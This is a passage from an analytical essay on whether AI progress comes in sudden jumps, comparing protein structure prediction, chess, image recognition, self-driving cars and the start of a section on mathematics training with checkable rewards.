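AlphaFold 2's jump is harder to measure, and its size depends on what one compares it with. In 2018 AlQuraishi drew a trend line that included the first AlphaFold. He wrote that if the trend continued, the average score on hard targets would reach about 85 in two more contests, which meant 2022. AlphaFold 2 reached about that level in 2020, making two contests' worth of progress in one.

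The scores in the table give a similar result. If the rise from about 40 to 60 equaled 1.8 contests of usual progress, a usual contest added about 11 points, and the further rise to 80 equaled nearly two more contests of progress. On that basis, the two versions of AlphaFold together were between three and four years ahead of the old trend, counting from 2016. This estimate is rough because AlQuraishi used each year's top teams, while Lupas and colleagues used the best model from any team.

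But AlQuraishi did not believe his own trend line would hold without new ideas. He explained in 2020 that he had expected programs to get the overall shape right by about 2022 and to score above 90 on most targets only in the late 2020s. By that standard, AlphaFold 2 made five contests' worth of progress in one, which put it eight years ahead. He had thought the fine details might be out of reach without simulating the physics. Much of his surprise, then, was that progress did not slow down where he had expected.

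Another possible baseline is the rate of progress from 2002 to 2016. If scores on hard targets had been rising by one point per contest, a 20-point gain would equal 40 years of progress. That rate is so close to zero that a small change in it changes the answer by decades, so this baseline is not much use. The CASP10 to CASP12 rate is better, but it relies on only three contests, and AlQuraishi advised taking it with "a mountainful of salt".

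A jump of two to eight years is smaller than the roughly ten years for AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, and below the level that AI Impacts calls moderate, but it still shocked people in the field. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* compares AlphaFold 2 with the 145 other entries by z-score, which measures how far each entry was above the average. AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244 and the runner-up's to 92. On the hardest targets, other teams' best models mostly had accuracy scores below 60, roughly the first AlphaFold's level two years earlier, although the organisers rated the 2020 targets as harder than those of the previous few contests.

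### The two-year interval and the ceiling

CASP is held every two years, so even gradual improvement appears as a step in its results. If DeepMind's program had got slightly better every week between the end of 2018 and the summer of 2020, the results would have looked the same. A yearly contest might have shown two rises of half the size. The two-year gap leaves few points from which to estimate a trend, but it does not make the jump larger by the formula, which subtracts elapsed time.

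AlQuraishi argued that the two-year interval between contests also held the field back, because groups guarded their discoveries until the results came out. Machine learning researchers typically shared results within months. His main example is the separate work of Xu's and Zhang's groups. On this account, the contest left ideas unused in different laboratories, and a team that shared everything internally could combine similar ideas all at once. If he is right, the interval made the jump bigger as well as more visible.

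The ceiling at 100 hides part of AlphaFold 2's lead on the easier proteins, where the next-best model might already score 85, leaving only 15 points to gain. It also guarantees that the curve flattens afterwards. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report a small improvement for single proteins in 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. They think that predictions for most proteins already match experiments as closely as experimental error allows.

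A graph of CASP scores shows a long flat stretch, a steep rise and another flat stretch. The second flat stretch reflects the scale more than the method's progress, though the graph alone could suggest that the method appeared suddenly and then stopped improving. A stricter score, GDT_HA, uses cutoffs half as large as those of GDT_TS. A model in which every atom is 1.5 Å out scores 75 on GDT_TS and 50 on GDT_HA, so the stricter score leaves more room to improve. When AlQuraishi plotted the 2018 results using GDT_HA, the field looked much further from a solution.

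### An archive in place of a simulator

Nobody had a fast simulator for protein folding. A computer can in principle work out how a protein folds from the forces between its atoms, but when the first CASP teams tried to refine their models by minimising a calculated energy, they seemed only to make them worse. Later physical methods had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not work on large ones. AlphaFold therefore had no equivalent of self-play in Go, where every game ends with an exact result. DeepMind got more out of the archive by adding predictions to the training data, but the network could have learned little from them if experimenters had not first supplied a large number of real structures.

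The Protein Data Bank, the answer key described earlier, provided verification that had in effect already been paid for. Lupas and colleagues wrote that the data cost "many billions of dollars" of public money over decades. Even $3.5 billion would be a hundred times the estimated cost of the computing behind AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind did not have to pay for the data. AlQuraishi reported that training AlphaFold 2 took roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips for several weeks, which was a lot of computing for a university but not for a large technology company.

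New protein structures for testing predictions remained scarce. The CASP organisers count 1,300 targets over the first sixteen contests, or about 80 per contest, and each structure had to be determined by experiment. AlphaGo Zero finished more than 1,300 games in its first few minutes of training.

This weakens the claim that AlphaFold was a jump in a field with little prior investment. Little was invested in prediction, but a lot was invested in the data that made good prediction possible. A gradualist can fairly say that fifty years of expensive preparation came before the jump. But the archive alone was not enough to produce accurate predictions. Every team could download it, and in 2020 only one got a median score above 90.

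It therefore matters how many other subjects already have a similar archive. Hassabis thinks many problems fit the criteria that made Go and proteins suitable. AlQuraishi was more doubtful, at least about biology. He wrote that protein structure prediction suited DeepMind perfectly because it had a clear measure of success and a contest every two years, and that science is almost never like that. He expected that, beyond proteins and the molecules that bind to them, DeepMind would quite quickly run out of problems with both clear objectives and large datasets.

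The objective was precise, but narrower than "protein folding" suggests. GDT_TS compares one predicted shape with one experimental shape, so it cannot capture the fact that many proteins switch between several shapes. A prediction can also score well overall and still be wrong at the small site where a drug would bind. AlphaFold 2 solved the part of the problem that the score measured, which is also the part for which the archive had most of the answers.

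The benchmark was public and hard to cheat on, but it was not fixed, because each contest uses different proteins. In the past the organisers tried to keep track of how difficult the proteins were, and now they choose them partly for being difficult. CASP's call for targets for the 2026 contest gives the rule of thumb that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it. Low scores in future contests may therefore reflect harder proteins rather than slower progress.

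Of the four properties, the small size of the field is the most debatable here. AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with researchers probably in the low hundreds, had been working on the problem for decades. DeepMind's team in 2018 had about ten people. He contrasted protein structure, a central problem of biochemistry, with Go, which had only "a handful of researchers" and no direct use outside the game.

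The large drug companies did not compete, although they employed hundreds of thousands of people and had an obvious interest in protein structures. Some had private collections that rivalled the public archive for certain families of proteins. Yet according to AlQuraishi they had spent "virtually no resources" on better methods of prediction. He compared this to a drug company winning an image-recognition contest because no technology company had bothered to work on the problem. Academic groups had few professional software engineers, lost their students and junior researchers every few years, and rewarded individual work, whereas DeepMind could put a whole team on one goal. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of the first AlphaFold's gain came from good ideas and half from sophisticated engineering.

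The field was therefore neglected relative to its importance, but it was not small in the way computer Go was. This makes a field's smallness harder to use in an argument. If a few hundred specialists working for decades count as a small field whenever a better-organised team beats them, then a great many fields are small, and an outsider could make a surprising advance in any of them.

### Complexes, antibodies and RNA

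Since 2020, CASP has tested methods like AlphaFold's on other molecules. The objectives are about as clear as for single proteins, but the amount of data varies widely, so these contests help separate the effect of plentiful data from the effect of a clear objective.

Many proteins work in complexes of several chains that fit together. In 2020 AlQuraishi estimated that there were about a tenth as many known structures for complexes as for single proteins. He still expected good predictions fairly soon, because separate proteins pack together much as parts of a single protein do. In 2022 Kryshtafovych and colleagues saw a huge gain, which they credited to AlphaFold's methods. Their score for complexes runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether a model has the right contacts between the chains. The median of the best scores was about 0.8 in 2024, slightly higher than in 2022, though the targets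 may have been easier.

In *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023) found that no group stood out at predicting single proteins in 2022, and that most of the top teams were using AlphaFold 2 in some way. DeepMind's advantage as a competitor had disappeared within two years because others had adopted its method.

Complexes of an antibody and the molecule it binds are harder to predict. The two have not evolved together over millions of years, so comparing sequences from different species gives no clue about where they touch. In 2024 the best team on these complexes combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method and tried many candidate structures. It had some impressive successes, but scores were still poor for three of the eight complexes.

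RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, also folds into complicated shapes. CASP added it in 2022 in the hope that the new methods would carry over, but they did not. CASP also scores RNA predictions with GDT_TS. At the 2024 contest, which had 42 RNA targets, almost all predictions were poor unless there was a related structure to copy, and the best neural networks were no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no apparent improvement since 2022. They think the main reason is probably the shortage of data. Experimenters added only 116 structures of RNA alone to the Protein Data Bank in 2024.

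Partway through the 2026 contest, CASP (2026) counted 103 groups that had sent in RNA structures, against 99 for single proteins, so lack of interest is not a good explanation for why RNA prediction did not jump. RNA also had a precise objective, a public contest and the example of AlphaFold to follow. The absence of a jump is therefore good evidence that the archive was a large part of what made AlphaFold 2 possible. It is not conclusive, because the forces that hold RNA together are different and may be harder to predict.

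Even general-purpose AI systems seem to rely on the archive when they predict proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, December 2026) tested AI agents that write and run their own code. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without that access. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

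Results from the 2026 contest started to come out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best candidate. Mao and Yang give rankings but no accuracy scores, so we can't tell from their report whether the field as a whole has improved since 2024.

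There are signs of progress on RNA. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, describes RNAbpFlow, a model from Virginia Tech that works from the RNA sequence and information about which bases pair up, without a large database of related sequences. In a blind test it got 12 of 14 structures right, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3, although methods that use related sequences still have some advantage on larger and more complicated molecules. Fourteen targets are not many, but if the result holds up, better methods can make up for some of the missing data, and progress on RNA may not require an archive as large as the one for proteins.

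## Chess and image recognition: clear objectives without a large jump

Chess has an objective as precise as Go's, and a computer can simulate it just as perfectly. Unlike Go, chess had a long history of steady work by many people. Alan Turing published a chess program on paper in 1951, companies were selling chess computers by the 1980s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs improved throughout, but no single advance was nearly as large as AlphaGo's.

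### The Swedish rating list

The best long record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which until 2023 played chess programs against one another on standard hardware and published their Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose in roughly a straight line, with no jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress. AI Impacts considered only one departure from the trend notable, a jump of about four years' worth of progress in 2008.

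That year the top rating rose from 2,935 to 3,238. It had been rising by about 57 points a year since 1984, so the 303-point gain equals a little over five years of progress made in one year, a jump of about four years. But a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved some programs to a much faster computer. The average program on the list gained 120 points, which suggests that the new computer accounted for about that much. The remaining 180 points or so would be a jump of only about two years.

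The top rating then hardly moved for five years. In 2013 it was 3,241, slightly below what a steady gain of 57 points a year from 2007 would have produced. Rybka 3 had brought forward a few years of progress without changing the long-run rate.

Chess programs also took a long time to get from weak human play to better than any human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that this took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. In 1957, the first complete chess program may have had a rating of around 800, the level of a human beginner. In 2006, a version of Rybka reached 2,902, which no human has ever matched. The starting point is uncertain because AI Impacts could not find the source of the 1957 rating. The estimate does not use Deep Blue's victory as the end point because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall.

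Go also took 49 years to get from the first program, in 1968, to clearly superhuman play, in 2017. But a larger share of the progress came at the end in Go than in chess.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind applied the method behind AlphaGo Zero to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the new program, AlphaZero. It kept AlphaGo Zero's training loop with a few changes, such as allowing for draws. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate 44 million practice games in nine hours. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish, a free program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship.

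Stockfish, a traditional chess engine, examined about 70 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that people had written and tuned, using factors such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. Its alpha-beta search assumes that each side will pick its best move and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second but chose them much more selectively.

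In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* includes reactions from leading players, several of whom were amazed. Grandmaster Wesley So thought AlphaZero's rating might be 3,700 or even close to 4,000.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the match conditions. He pointed out that each side had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it spend longer on critical moves. He also said that DeepMind had used a year-old version, given it too little memory for storing positions it had already examined, and run it on more processor threads than anyone had properly tested. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero was using a supercomputer while Stockfish had something like a laptop. AlphaZero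 did use hardware on that scale for training, but it played the match on one machine with four TPUs.

DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a 1,000-game match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and according to chess24, Stockfish had the same configuration as in a championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish, and beat the original version even with a tenth of the thinking time.

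AlphaZero was clearly the stronger program, but Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. Under the standard Elo formula, the first match implies a lead of 100 points and the second only 52. At the usual rate of progress, 52 points is less than a year's improvement, and the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat was at least a year old.

Stockfish's programmers soon made up the difference. Stockfish 11, released about two years after the first match, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, and it still used a handwritten scoring formula. The developers had made hundreds of changes since version 10, which together added 50 points. Volunteers lend their computers to test each change in thousands of games, which is a good way to find small improvements and probably one reason progress was so smooth.

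Neural networks eventually took over. In 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small network for scoring positions but kept the old search method. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the idea came from shogi, or Japanese chess, and that the network runs quickly on ordinary processors. Stockfish 12 was 130 Elo points stronger than version 11 (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). Version 16.1 removed the handwritten scoring formula. The latest version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026 and is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18.

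The table applies the formula for a jump to each of these advances. It uses a rate of 57 points a year, which is how fast the top Swedish rating rose between 1984 and 2007.

| Advance | Gain in Elo | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 and a faster computer (2008) | 303 | 5.3 | 1 | 4 |
| AlphaZero over Stockfish 8, first match | 100 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaZero over Stockfish 8, second match | 52 | 0.9 | at least 1 | none |
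| Stockfish 12 over Stockfish 11 | 130 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

AlphaZero therefore made no visible jump in the chess trend. Part of the apparent smoothness at the top may come from strong programs drawing most of their games, which squeezes their ratings together. The best Swedish rating rose by only 44 points in 2020, when Stockfish 12 took the lead, and by 13 more over the next three years. But this squeezing can hardly hide a ten-year jump by AlphaZero, because Stockfish's programmers improved it by more than AlphaZero's margin of victory within about two years, using the old kind of evaluation.

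### A jump in generality?

AlphaZero looks more sudden when compared only with other self-taught chess programs. Silver and colleagues mention Giraffe, a 2015 program that learned to score chess positions through self-play and reached international master level, a rating of roughly 2,400. AI Impacts puts AlphaZero just below 3,500. Self-taught programs therefore gained about a thousand points in two years, though there are too few earlier ones to say how many years of progress at the previous rate that represents. Anyone tracking only the best chess program would have missed this rise until self-taught programs caught up with traditional ones.

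AlphaZero was also unusual in playing chess, shogi and Go with one method. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. AI Impacts would count this as evidence for more jumps around the arrival of general AI if it was a jump in generality and researchers had already been trying to improve generality. The group did not investigate either condition. Even if both held, one case among many areas of AI research would not show where to expect the next jump.

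Silver and colleagues cite research on general game-playing programs going back to the 1990s and describe the results as comparatively weak. Weak results despite this earlier work make a jump in generality more plausible, although nobody seems to have measured the earlier trend. AlphaZero used the same training method for several games, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each, and the copy that learned chess could not play Go. A single program that learned chess and could then play Go well would have been much closer to the general capability that a broad jump involves.

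### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

Image recognition also had a clear objective and a public benchmark. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have labelled by content. In an annual contest that began in 2010, teams trained programs on over a million of these images, in 1,000 categories, and the programs then labelled new ones. A photograph can contain more than one thing, so a program could give five labels and was right if the correct one was among them. Checking took almost no time because people had done the labelling beforehand, much as biologists had supplied the answers for protein structure prediction.

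The winning program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional neural network (a type that looks for the same small patterns all over an image), lowered it to 16.4%. AI Museum gives 15.3% for AlexNet, which is the figure for an entry trained on additional images, and 26.2% for that year's runner-up. AlexNet still made far more mistakes than a careful person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error rate of 5.1% for the better human annotator.

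AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates a jump of three, four or six years, depending on the scale used for the error rate. The lowest figure comes from the error rate itself, which had fallen by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points. That equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier pace, or a jump of 2.9 years after subtracting the year that had passed. But going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%, so AI Impacts also tried two scales that give more credit for reductions at low error rates. The logarithm of the error rate gives four years and its reciprocal gives six.

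All three estimates depend on a trend with only two data points. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, the first estimate would have been over six years instead of three. If it had been one percentage point lower, the estimate would have been about a year and a half.

The jump may have been larger, because the runner-up in 2012 had a slightly higher error rate than the previous year's winner, so the older methods seem to have stalled. Without AlexNet, the best error rate would have fallen by an average of 1.2 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2012. At that pace, AlexNet's improvement equals almost eight years of progress. This is short of ten years, but the record is too brief to rule out a jump about as large as the one in Go. AI Impacts' finding is better read as a lack of clear evidence for a large jump than as evidence of smooth progress.

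### Was it the investment or the game?

Chess had a precise objective, a perfect simulator and over thirty years of public ratings, yet no large jump, so those properties are not enough to produce one. Image recognition fits that conclusion but is much weaker evidence for it. For anyone who thinks these properties explain the jump in Go, the obvious remaining difference between Go and chess is the size of the field. Thousands of small improvements had already made chess programs very strong before AlphaZero, whereas few people had worked on Go programs.

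But chess may have suited the older methods better. *Learning to Play* says that game-specific programming worked well for chess and shogi. Chess programmers could improve their scoring formulas for decades, and faster processors let their programs look further ahead. In Go, as described earlier, neither approach made much progress. On this account, Go would have had a jump even if many more people had worked on it, because they would have been stuck on the same problem.

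A poor fit with neural networks is not a convincing reason for the lack of a jump in chess, although chess may have suited the new methods less well than Go did. Silver and colleagues note that a pattern of stones in Go works the same way almost anywhere on the board, which is ideal for a convolutional network. Chess has rules that depend on position, such as those for pawns, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. But AlphaZero used the same network design for both games and played both very well. In Go, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero without the tricks that AlphaGo Zero had used to exploit the symmetry of the board. In chess, it beat the best program after a few hours of training, but that program was already strong, so the win was not a large jump.

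Shogi might help to decide whether earlier investment or the strength of the older methods explains the small jump in chess. The best shogi programs also used alpha-beta search, but they had only recently beaten human champions. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against the leading program, Elmo, which implies a lead of about 400 Elo points, compared with 52 in chess. If only the success of alpha-beta search mattered, we would expect the two leads to be closer. The larger lead is consistent with shogi programs having more easy improvements left. But shogi is also harder to search than chess, and draws, which narrow rating gaps, are far rarer, so the comparison does not settle the question.

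The two explanations are also hard to separate because each may cause the other. People invest in a problem when they can see progress, so a field whose methods have stalled may stay small. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists as an open question whether trends are smoother when people put more effort into them. The most plausible account of Go uses both explanations, in which the older methods left a large gap between computers and good human players, and few people had the money to try closing it with neural networks until DeepMind did.

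The two explanations have different implications for general AI. If investment makes progress smooth, the huge sums now going into AI are a reason to expect gradual improvement. If smooth progress depends instead on existing methods continuing to work, the money is a weaker reason to expect it, because a large field could still stall on some important ability and then improve suddenly when someone finds a better method.

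## Self-driving cars: an open-ended task with heavy investment

Companies have spent far more on self-driving cars than anyone spent on programs for chess or Go. A widely quoted McKinsey estimate put the industry's total at around $100 billion by 2022, nearly 3,000 times the estimated cost of the computing behind AlphaGo Zero. General Motors alone put more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise. These totals are rough because companies count self-driving spending differently. Driving lacks an agreed score, a fully realistic simulator, a quick way to check safety and a fixed public benchmark. If these four properties explain the jumps in Go and protein structure prediction, progress in driving should have been gradual.

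### What counts as driving well

A self-driving car has to do more than avoid hitting people, since a car that waits forever at a junction would never hit anyone. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists other things that matter, including travel time, obeying the law, fuel, passenger comfort and the effects on people outside the car. Training a program by trial and error requires combining all of these into one score. Passengers, cyclists, taxi companies and regulators would weight them differently, and Knox and colleagues found no rigorous method for deciding which of two ways of scoring is better.

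Researchers often reward habits that usually go with good driving, rather than good driving itself. Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably.

According to Waymo (2019), its self-driving software had covered more than 7 billion miles in simulation by the end of 2018, against 10 million on real roads. Go can be simulated exactly because its rules determine the board after each move, but a driving simulator has to predict what other people will do. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded car behind it carries on as before and runs into it, although a real driver would probably have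 slowed down.

Better simulators include models of how people react. Those models are least reliable in unusual situations, for which there is little data. Programmers also can't deliberately simulate an event that nobody has recorded or thought of. A large fleet regularly encounters what Waymo calls "edge cases", situations that a human driver might meet once in a lifetime or never.

Simulation did not fully prepare Waymo's cars for San Francisco. The company moved much more of its testing there in 2021, and Inside Autonomous Vehicles reports that its cars then averaged about 8,000 miles per disengagement, down from nearly 30,000 the year before. A disengagement happens when the safety driver takes over or the system switches off. One analyst guessed that the dense traffic and the many cyclists and pedestrians caused the drop.

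### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so it takes a long time to find out whether a self-driving car has fewer of them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how long in 2016. If crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*)

To be 95% confident that a car's true rate is below *r*, we need this chance to be 5% or less, which gives

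*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where its cars operate have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. By the statistical rule of three, a company would have to drive about 14 million miles (3 / 0.21) without such a crash to show that its cars do better. Waymo's cars drove 65,000 miles without a driver from January 2019 to September 2020, according to VentureBeat. Human drivers would average about 0.014 such crashes over that distance, so having none would have been almost no evidence of safety.

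Deaths are even rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That is slightly more than Waymo's cars had driven without a driver through June 2026. If one death occurs along the way, the total needed rises to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

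Waymo's cars now cover about 4 million miles a week, so they take less than a month to drive 14 million miles but well over a year to drive 275 million. By then the software has changed, a problem that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. By contrast, a match of 400 games was enough in AlphaGo Zero's training to decide whether a new version should replace the old one.

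### Why nobody can rank the companies

California's disengagement reports were the only standardised measure of self-driving technology available to the US public in 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). Companies that test cars on the state's roads must report how far the cars drove themselves and how often the self-driving system disengaged. In 2025, Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Nuro 646 (Consumer Watchdog, *New CA DMV Numbers*).

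Each company chooses where to test, and companies differ in what they report as a disengagement, so the figures do not show that Zoox's cars were three times as good as Waymo's. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the rate can also fall because safety drivers come to trust a car more, even if the car has not improved. The law firm Fenwick quotes Waymo's view that the metric "does not provide relevant insights", although Waymo had publicised its own improvement on it in 2019.

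Crash rates would be a better basis for comparison, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains why the public can't compare companies that way either. US companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group.)

### From desert races to half a million rides a week

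In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for 98% of a drive across the United States, while people worked the pedals. The US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004. None finished the 142-mile course, and the best got about seven miles. The next year five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six completed a course with traffic on a closed air base. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009.

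The forecasts of the following decade were far too optimistic. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Cruise planned a large robotaxi service for 2019, and according to Fortune (2025), Elon Musk pledged a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020. In Go, by contrast, some prominent experts had expected computers to take another decade to succeed.

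Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and extended it to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Cruise was its main rival until October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that regulators fined Cruise for being less than truthful about the crash, and that General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

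By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. NetChoice, an industry lobby group, puts the figure two years earlier at a tenth of that. Through June, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. They had been in about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

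Those are Waymo's own calculations, though it publishes the data behind them. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's figure. Across all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, there were 68% fewer overall but only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Sataua reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, but its corrections had not solved the problem. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, notes that the company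 had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a safety score based only on crashes would not have reflected the driving that California called an "imminent hazard". The 271-million-mile comparison doesn't address the state's concern either, because it uses human crash rates from surface streets, not freeways.

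### Looking for a jump

The largest improvement in this history probably came between the first two desert races, when the best distance rose from about seven miles to 132, an 18-fold gain in a year and a half. It may have been a jump in the narrow ability to follow a set route through empty desert. But because there were no earlier races to set a trend, nobody can say how many years of normal progress it represented.

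Waymo's disengagement figures include another candidate. Automotive Fleet reported that the rate fell by 75% in 2016, so the average distance between disengagements quadrupled.

| Year | Miles per disengagement, Waymo test cars in California | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | Automotive Fleet |
| 2016 | 5,000 | Automotive Fleet |
| 2017 | 5,595 | Waymo |
| 2018 | 11,017 | Waymo |
| 2020 | nearly 30,000 | Inside Autonomous Vehicles |
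| 2021 | about 8,000 | Inside Autonomous Vehicles |
| 2025 | 19,234 | Consumer Watchdog |

There is no good trend from before 2016, but from 2016 to 2020 the distance doubled about every year and a half. At that rate, quadrupling it would take three years. Waymo did it in one, a jump of at most about two years ahead of the trend. The move to San Francisco then erased an equally large gain, so the distance depends heavily on where the cars drive.

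A separate record comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a person has to supervise. Volunteers log how often they have to take over. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used these logs to estimate how long the software could drive before it had a 50% chance of needing the driver to step in. It found that this time doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for the equivalent figure in maths, science questions and programming.

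New Tesla versions have twice looked like large jumps in the volunteers' data. In January 2025, Musk celebrated figures in which version 13 went 724 highway miles between critical interventions, up from 85. Electrek later put the improvement at about twofold. Version 14.1 then seemed about 20 times better than version 13, which would equal seven years of progress at METR's rate. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth attributes that jump to a few unusually clean drives by early users.

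There was still a real gain. Roth's figures rise from 395 miles per critical disengagement for a version 13 release to 1,950 for version 14 by June 2026. These 2.3 doublings would take nearly four years at METR's rate but took roughly a year and a half, so the jump put progress a little over two years ahead of that rate. However, the volunteers are not a random sample of drivers and may use the software mostly where it works well.

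Deployment grew much faster than these measures of ability, but it grew steadily. Waymo's driverless mileage rose from 65,000 in September 2020 to about 22 million in June 2024, doubling roughly every five months. Growth slowed slightly over the next two years, with mileage doubling about every six and a half months.

Apart from the 2005 desert race, there is no sign of a jump of more than two or three years in either ability or deployment. That fits the idea that progress is gradual where the four properties are missing. But the lack of a good benchmark also makes jumps harder to detect, and a real five-year jump could be hard to tell from a change of route or a few lucky drives.

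### Did regulation and hardware hide a jump?

Self-driving cars could have suddenly become much better at driving even while regulators and factories held back their use. According to Waymo's filing with California's utilities commission, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed the company in November 2025 to expand into areas including San Diego and Sacramento, but Waymo also needed the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The supply of vehicles also limits expansion. Roth says Waymo has about 3,000 cars and that its manufacturing partner aims to build 2,000 a year.

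These limits do affect the number of rides. In 2023, after about 7 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were already in about 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, by the company's count. The latest figure, after 220 million miles, is 82% (Waymo, 2026). Much of the growth in rides since 2023 has therefore come from wider use of an ability Waymo already had. The number of rides makes the technology seem to have arrived years later than it did.

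Waymo's software could have kept improving while its crash figures held steady. Waymo removes the human driver only where it thinks the cars are safe enough, and it keeps moving into new places, so improvements may have gone into handling more cities and freeways instead of further reducing crashes.

Tesla's intervention data are a better answer to the objection. Tesla's software needs a supervising driver, so the company can release new versions without the approvals that a driverless taxi service needs. Version 14.2 went to about 1.5 million cars. So permits and a shortage of vehicles can't explain why the software took about 20 months to double the time it could drive without help. The cars' computers may be part of the reason, since Electrek reports that older Teslas can't run the newer versions.

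## Mathematics: rapid gains by general-purpose models where answers can be checked

Mathematics, like Go, has an exact objective, because a proof is either valid or not. But as with driving, the companies behind the recent results were already spending heavily, in this case on models for general use. They are also the largest companies in AI. If jumps happen mainly in small fields, AI should have improved at mathematics gradually.

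### Learning from answers a program can check

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Companies can then improve its mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which lets the model practise on questions that a program can mark. In a common version, training goes like this:

1. The program gives the model a question with a known answer.
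2. The model writes several attempts, each with its working. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
3. The program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
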